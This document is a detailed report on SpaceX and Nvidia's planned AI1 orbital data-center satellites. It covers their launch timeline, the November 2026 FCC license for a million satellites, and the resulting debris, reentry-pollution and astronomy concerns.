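SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named, but the two companies want to turn the design into a reference architecture that others can build on. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) mentions other AI spacecraft as possible users.

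The most likely candidates for Kyber Galaxy are the companies that signed up for an earlier, different Nvidia product. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, which it said could do up to 25 times as much AI computing as the H100, the chip on Starcloud's first satellite. Moss, in *Nvidia unveils Space-1 Vera Rubin for orbital data centers*, lists six future users: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler, Planet, Sophia Space and Starcloud. *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says six companies had already deployed the platform. Moss's version is more plausible, because the Tom's Hardware article also says the module had no release date. Any of the six would need a satellite with several times the power of Starlink V3 to use Kyber Galaxy.

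Nvidia promotes two uses: answering queries from Earth and analyzing satellite data near where it is collected. TechSpot considers the second more concrete. GeekRadar gives the example of a satellite that photographs a flood and sends down only the useful parts of the picture. Such processing already works on a small scale without a half-tonne supercomputer. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2, for example, identifies cloud-covered images on board. Image analysis is a good reason to put some AI chips in orbit, but it would hardly provide enough work for thousands of new AI1 satellites a year, so SpaceX's plan still depends on customers on the ground.

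### The first launch moves to late 2027

On August 24, the day Nvidia confirmed that it was adapting its rack for the first satellite, Musk wrote on X that the system would go to orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". KOCPC quotes the post in full. Some reports, including ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026), attribute the date to Nvidia, but Nvidia's press release that day did not give a launch date.

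Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's chief operating officer, has since given a similar date. According to 胡, she said the first AI1 units would launch at the end of 2027, and SpaceX would first test computing hardware on its Starlink internet and mobile phone satellites.

| Statement or report | First AI1 in orbit | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 1 | "As early as 2028" | No date |
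| SpaceX in investor meetings, June | Late 2027, as a demonstration | No date |
| Musk's video, June 8 | No date | 1 gigawatt per year by the end of 2027 |
| Musk on X, August 24 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | "Significant scale" in 2028 |
| Jin, October 2 | Prototypes in early 2027 | Series production by the end of 2027 |
| Shotwell, reported by 胡 on November 26 | End of 2027 | No date |
| Nvidia, December 1 | 2027 | No date |

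Jin's date for prototypes comes from earlier statements, so Musk's August post and Shotwell's remarks are better guides. The tests on Starlink satellites may have replaced the early prototypes. Apart from the video, SpaceX's own dates have changed little. In June it privately told investors that a demonstration would take place in late 2027, which is almost exactly what Musk and Shotwell said later.

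Nvidia's date is a target too. Its December announcement includes the standard warning that it will offer products "when-and-if-available".

### What chips on Starlink satellites could show

The tests are a sensible step, because SpaceX launches Starlink satellites often and can add a few chips to them cheaply. They could also show how often chips fail in orbit, which is the most important data for estimating AI1's cost. If SpaceX flew one GPU on each of 100 satellites for six months, it would collect 50 GPU-years of data. It should see two or three failures if the failure rate is 5 percent a year, and seven or eight if it is 15 percent. That is a small sample, but no company has published anything comparable from orbit.

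The same test would provide even more information about silent errors. If the GPUs were as sensitive as Google's TPU and received the same dose, SpaceX would see about 450 wrong results. But the actual dose would probably be lower than on AI1, because most Starlink satellites fly lower than AI1 will and avoid the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field lets more charged particles through.

SpaceX can't test the hardest parts of AI1 on a Starlink satellite. A Starlink has no room for 1,000 square meters of solar array or a 175-kilowatt cooling loop, and a few GPUs would produce only a few kilowatts of heat. SpaceX will have to test the large radiators on AI1 itself, so it won't know whether they work in orbit until the end of 2027.

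### What is left of the one-gigawatt target

With a first launch in the fourth quarter, SpaceX has almost no chance of reaching one gigawatt per year by the end of 2027. Even if the annual rate were calculated from December alone, SpaceX would have to launch 83 megawatts that month, or about 480 satellites at average power. That would take 17 to 30 Starship flights, compared with four in the first eleven months of 2026. SpaceX would also have to build those satellites before it knew whether the first ones worked.

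Musk did not mention the target in his August post, but his promise of "significant scale in 2028" was more cautious and included no number. In NVIDIA's December announcement, he gave no date. He said that the "most economically compelling place to put compute will be space" and that full reuse of Starship would make it possible to launch the satellites in large numbers. The prospectus had similarly tied the economics to full reuse.

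Starlink's early years suggest that 2028 is ambitious too. SpaceX launched two Starlink prototypes in February 2018 and the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, 15 months later. A similar gap would put the first large batches of AI1 in early 2029. SpaceX has much more experience now and could move faster, but AI1 is harder to cool and unfold than the first Starlinks were.

SpaceX's financial results are a poor guide to its progress so far on orbital computing. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reports that SpaceX announced a surge in revenue and the exclusive commitment to Nvidia in early August, in its first quarterly report as a listed company. On October 29, a Yicai headline described computing as half of SpaceX's business, but all of that computing is on the ground.

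A few prototypes would barely show up in SpaceX's accounts. Ten AI1 satellites at $20 million each would cost $200 million, a little over 1 percent of the nearly $16 billion that the company spent on AI infrastructure in the second quarter. Mass production would be easy to see. At Deutsche Bank's estimate of $13,000 per kilowatt, building one gigawatt of satellites a year would cost $13 billion to $19 billion without the chips, compared with the $8 billion that SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses together spent on equipment and buildings in 2025. If SpaceX plans to launch on that scale in 2028, its spending on satellites should start to rise sharply during 2027.

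## November 2026: the US license and the dispute over debris and astronomy

On November 25, 2026, ten months after SpaceX applied, the FCC licensed up to one million orbital data center satellites. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the decision "opens a bold new frontier" for computing, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). SpaceX can now launch its first AI1 satellites in late 2027 as planned, but for now only into the lowest of the orbits it wants to use.

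### What the FCC approved

SpaceX had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers, but the FCC approved a range of 500 to 1,002. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that the range contains six separate bands. Two are entirely below 600 kilometers, and the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for those. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher. Before launching to them, SpaceX must apply to change its license and submit a final debris plan.

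The two lower bands seem to be a late addition. SpaceX's March reply to its critics, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), described four groups of satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 kilometers. The FCC then asked whether SpaceX wanted exactly that arrangement or more flexibility. SpaceX can't yet launch the satellites it described first. Musk's June figure for AI1, 600 to 800 kilometers, is also outside the two bands that are open now. Flying a little lower would expose AI1 to slightly more drag and slightly longer eclipses.

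The radio part of the license is small because lasers will carry nearly all the data. If a satellite's laser links fail, the license lets SpaceX check on it and send it commands over two backup bands, 18.8 to 19.3 and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz. SpaceX must use these bands on the no-interference terms it offered in January.

SpaceX had asked the FCC for an exemption from its usual six- and nine-year deadlines, but the FCC gave it much later deadlines instead. The table shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to launch if it did only the minimum and each satellite lasted five years.

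| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites working in their assigned orbits | Launches needed per year since the previous deadline | Average computing power at 175 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – | 175 kilowatts |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 17.5 gigawatts |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 87.5 gigawatts |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 175 gigawatts |

The intervals of 7, 9, 12 and 14 years match those that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, uses for large constellations. The first deadline is six years after the planned first launch, which gives SpaceX a lot of time. On Musk's June schedule, the company would have a million satellites in orbit by the autumn of 2030.

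The last step is far harder, because launching 300,000 of the enlarged satellites a year, at 16 to 28 per Starship, would take 10,700 to 18,750 flights. Missing a later deadline would probably not be a disaster, however, since under the FCC's usual rules an operator that falls short keeps the satellites it has in orbit and loses the right to launch the rest.

### Where a dead satellite goes

The FCC normally requires operators to bring down satellites in low orbits within five years of the end of their missions. SpaceX wants permission to move some of its higher satellites to a disposal orbit around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun instead. The FCC put off that decision. SpaceX has to justify each alternative before it launches any satellite that would use it.

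Sending AI1 to an orbit around the Sun would take a lot of propellant. A satellite with efficient, low-thrust engines needs a total velocity change of about 7 kilometers per second to spiral away from the Earth. With the argon thrusters on recent Starlink satellites, propellant would make up about a quarter of the satellite's starting weight, or around 0.9 tonnes of the enlarged AI1's estimated 3.6. Lowering it from 800 to 300 kilometers, where the air soon brings it down, takes about 40 kilograms of propellant. Moving it to a disposal orbit around the Earth would also take little propellant, but the satellites would stay there for centuries or longer.

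The license also has no bearing on whether the satellites will work or make money. SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* repeats an Ars Technica estimate that deploying the constellation would cost at least $1 trillion. That is only $1 million per satellite, less than a quarter of the estimated price of the chips on each one.

### The objections and the FCC's answers

Amazon and Viasat, which both compete with Starlink, opposed the application. Amazon, whose subsidiary Kuiper Systems is building an internet constellation, considered it speculative. Companies sometimes apply for far more satellites than they can build, which can hold up competitors that need the same frequencies or orbits. Amazon and Viasat had commercial reasons to want a refusal, but they also had good grounds to object because the application contained no satellite design. SpaceX had argued in the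 application that its record of launching satellites made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative".

The FCC relies mainly on deadlines to prevent speculation, and they are weak. SpaceX can hold a license for a million satellites until November 2033 with none in operation, and until November 2035 with only one. The FCC dealt more convincingly with interference, which mattered to Viasat because its satellites use nearby frequencies. The backup link has no protection from interference and has to give way to all other users, so it is unlikely to interfere much with Viasat's satellites.

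The Secure World Foundation, a US organization that works on the safe use of space, recommended approval in stages in its *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026). The FCC had already taken a staged approach in January, when it approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites but deferred another 14,988, including those meant to fly above 600 kilometers, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026).

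The FCC adopted part of this approach for the data centers. SpaceX needs a second approval to use higher orbits, but not to grow from a hundred satellites to a hundred thousand. SpaceX will instead report to the agency twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often it had to respond to a close approach. These reports would reveal a problem early. A staged license would also have forced SpaceX to solve the problem before adding more satellites.

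Environmental groups wanted the FCC to study the effects on the atmosphere and the night sky before deciding. In March the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) complained that SpaceX had dismissed such concerns as "baseless fearmongering" without addressing them. The FCC mostly settled the matter on September 30, eight weeks before it issued the license, when it exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The license then waived any additional review by the FCC, according to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

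Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*). The criticism is fair whatever the law requires. The FCC has long assumed that satellites are too harmless to need individual reviews, and in 2022 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that it check whether this was still true for large constellations. That assumption is much harder to defend for a million satellites of several tonnes each than for anything the agency had considered before.

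### One failure in a hundred

A satellite that breaks down in orbit can no longer maneuver to avoid collisions or lower its orbit. The US government's goal for large constellations is to dispose of at least 99 percent of satellites successfully. A constellation of one million that just met this goal would leave 10,000 dead satellites in each five-year generation, or an average of 2,000 a year.

How much this matters depends on how long the dead satellites stay in orbit. AI1 would fall faster than most satellites because it is large for its weight. An enlarged AI1 tumbling with its wings open would present an average of about 500 square meters to the thin air. The table gives rough times for it to fall in average solar conditions. The last column shows how many dead satellites would eventually be in orbit if the whole constellation flew at a given altitude.

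| Altitude | Time to fall | Dead satellites in orbit at 2,000 failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 590 km | Less than a year | 1,500 |
| 686 km | 3 years | 6,000 |
| 800 km | 14 years | 28,000 |
| 1,002 km | More than 80 years | More than 160,000 |

Solar activity could change these times by a factor of two or three, but the trend is clear enough to justify the FCC's caution about the higher bands. A dead AI1 would meet the five-year rule on its own up to roughly 700 kilometers. At 1,002 kilometers, a 1 percent failure rate would leave debris in orbit for generations.

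A satellite whose wings never opened would take many times longer to fall from any of these altitudes. SpaceX releases Starlink satellites in a low orbit and tests them before raising them, so that any that fail early come down quickly, and it could do the same with AI1.

### Steering a million satellites

Starlink satellites made about 145,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to the end of May 2025, a rate of around 40 per satellite per year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second. The actual number could be higher because there would be more satellites to avoid.

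Suppose SpaceX divided a million satellites evenly among six bands, each 50 kilometers thick. By a simple calculation, a piece of debris circling inside the band at 700 kilometers would pass within 1 kilometer of an AI1 about every 100 minutes, or once per orbit. If none of the satellites moved out of the way, the debris would hit one in a little over a year. Thousands of pieces of debris in the band would then cause several collisions a day.

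The satellites will maneuver to avoid collisions, which SpaceX has a very good record of doing. Most AI1s would also be less dangerous to each other than the total suggests, because satellites that follow the same dawn-dusk path travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, and one company would control them all. The danger comes mainly from debris, dead satellites and other operators' satellites on crossing paths, which can meet an AI1 at 10 kilometers per second or more. Operators can't avoid most debris smaller than about 10 centimeters because they can't track it.

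The worst case is a failure that affects many satellites at once, such as a bad software update or a severe solar storm. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimates how soon a serious collision would happen if every satellite in low orbit could no longer steer. Operators would have had months to recover in 2018, but only a few days by 2025. With 70 times as many satellites, each much larger than a typical Starlink, they might have only minutes.

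In 2009 a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 kilometers, in the middle of the altitude range SpaceX is licensed to use. The collision left more than 2,000 pieces large enough to track, and many were still in orbit over a decade later. AI1's thin wings would produce fewer dangerous fragments than a solid satellite of the same size, but its body and half-tonne computer would break up as a conventional satellite does.

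### What burns up in the atmosphere

If SpaceX avoids leaving satellites in orbit, nearly all of them will burn up in the atmosphere instead. With a million satellites that last five years each, about 550 would reenter every day:

200,000 satellites a year × 3.6 tonnes = 720,000 tonnes a year

Meteoroids and space dust bring roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes of material into the atmosphere a year, so the satellites would add around 50 times as much. Satellites also contain a much higher proportion of aluminum than meteoroids, which are only about 1 percent aluminum. As a satellite burns, some of its aluminum turns into tiny aluminum oxide particles, which drift down into the stratosphere over years or decades.

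Scientists have already found such metals in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports on samples that a research plane collected at high altitude. About 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from rockets and satellites. The study did not find that the metals were doing any damage.

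Researchers have modeled the effects of larger amounts. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) simulated a 250-kilogram satellite burning up and found that it would produce about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide particles, which could speed up the reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone. Maloney and colleagues (2025) modeled the release of 10,000 tonnes of aluminum oxide a year, which they considered possible by 2040 with about 60,000 satellites in low orbit. In their simulation, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to 1.5 °C, and the winds around the South Pole weakened.

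If AI1 produced as much aluminum oxide per kilogram as the satellite in the first study, a full constellation would release about 86,000 tonnes a year, almost nine times the amount in the second study. The real figure may be lower, because AI1 consists largely of solar panels and may contain a smaller share of aluminum. Nobody has measured how these particles affect ozone in the real atmosphere, so the harm could be small. But SpaceX has less evidence against this objection than against the others, because its experience with Starlink involves far less mass.

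The disposal orbits that SpaceX wants would reduce this pollution because satellites raised into them would not burn up, but each satellite would remain in orbit as a large piece of debris. The FCC will have to weigh the pollution against the debris when it considers the higher bands.

Some parts could also reach the ground. The US limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone per reentry. That is strict enough for a single satellite, but 200,000 reentries a year at that limit would injure or kill an average of 20 people annually. SpaceX designs its Starlink satellites to burn up completely and would have to achieve the same with a dense half-tonne computer.

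### Dawn and dusk

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the license, according to Grossman. Its members worry most about sunlight reflected toward the ground. The enlarged AI1 has about 1,000 square meters of solar panels. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites a span of 70 to 75 meters. According to GeekRadar, the society objected that larger satellites in higher orbits could stay bright for longer.

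People on the ground wouldn't see satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit all night, even though the satellites are in sunlight almost all the time. The satellites form a ring that passes over each place at around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local solar time. Near the equator, the ring drops below the horizon within about two hours of sunset and comes back about two hours before sunrise. Much of the time when the ring is visible is twilight, when most telescopes aren't observing, though astronomers use twilight to look for asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction.

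Winter at higher latitudes is worse. At 6 p.m. in late December, the sky over London is fully dark, but the satellites passing almost overhead would still be in sunlight. The ring would stay above the horizon for several more hours. For every 100,000 satellites in the ring, the number SpaceX needs by 2035, about 4,500 would be more than 30 degrees above the horizon when the ring was overhead. A person can see about that many stars at once under a very dark sky.

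AI1's brightness depends on the angle of its wings, which face the Sun. An observer sees them nearly edge-on at dusk and sees mostly their unlit backs later in the evening. Over London in December, the lit side would be tilted about 18 degrees toward the ground. If the panels scattered 1 to 5 percent of the sunlight in all directions, an AI1 at 650 kilometers would have a magnitude between about 0.5 and 2.5. Lower magnitudes are brighter, so it would be somewhere between the brightest stars and those of the Big Dipper. Astronomers have asked operators to keep satellites at magnitude 7 or fainter, just too faint to see with the naked eye. AI1 would be roughly 75 to 350 times brighter than that limit.

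This estimate is rough, but observations of a real satellite suggest it is reasonable. Nandakumar and colleagues reported in 2023 that BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a flat antenna of 64 square meters, reached magnitude 0.4. Its antenna faced the ground, which is less favorable for astronomy than AI1's orientation, but AI1 has about 16 times the area.

SpaceX has made its Starlink satellites fainter by using dark materials, adding a film that reflects sunlight away from the Earth, and turning their solar panels. Turning the panels should work well for AI1. Tilting the wings by 18 degrees would turn them edge-on to people directly below and reduce their power by only 5 percent, which the enlarged array can spare while it is new. People farther toward the Sun would still see the lit side, so the tilt would help some observatories more than others.

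Tilting the satellites would not hide them from infrared telescopes. The radiators, at 55 °C, and the warm backs of the solar wings emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers. Infrared telescopes on the ground observe at 8 to 13 micrometers because the air is transparent at those wavelengths. They would also see AI1 in the Earth's shadow, at least until it cooled.

The planned satellites would also affect telescopes in space, because several of these telescopes orbit below or among them. Borlaff and colleagues (2025) simulated 560,000 satellites, about the number that companies had proposed before SpaceX's application. In the simulation, satellite trails crossed about 40 percent of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and more than 96 percent of those from three newer telescopes. Removing a trail with software does not recover a faint galaxy or asteroid behind it.

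*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, an article on SpacePolicyOnline (2026), also lists radio astronomy as a concern. AI1's laser links would help, since the satellites would rarely transmit by radio. Their electronics could still leak radio noise, as Starlink satellites do, and AI1 would convert several times as much power as a Starlink satellite.

Astronomers have few ways to enforce any of this. In July, after receiving more than 1,800 public comments, the FCC approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite with a large mirror that would light parts of the Earth at night. Randolph (2026) wrote in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that the ruling left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites. SpaceX has cooperated with astronomers on Starlink, but it can decide for itself how much power or money to give up to keep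 the sky darker.

### The other applicants

SpaceX was the first of several applicants to get a US license of this kind. Starcloud has asked for 88,000 satellites. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, applied on March 19 for 51,600 under the name Project Sunrise, according to SoftwareSeni. The Center for Space Environmentalism has also filed comments on proposals by Orbital Compute and Cowboy Space Corporation. When the FCC licensed SpaceX, it said it was still reviewing other orbital data center proposals and would decide on them under its regular procedures.

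Starcloud and Blue Origin together want about 140,000 satellites, a seventh of SpaceX's number but still ten times as many as all the working satellites now in orbit. They also want many of the same sunlit orbits as SpaceX. Amazon, which like Blue Origin was founded by Jeff Bezos, had warned about collisions and debris in SpaceX's plan, and the FCC will have to consider the same risks in Blue Origin's. Each new license makes the next application harder to judge, because a satellite may be safe in an empty orbital band but not among a hundred thousand others.
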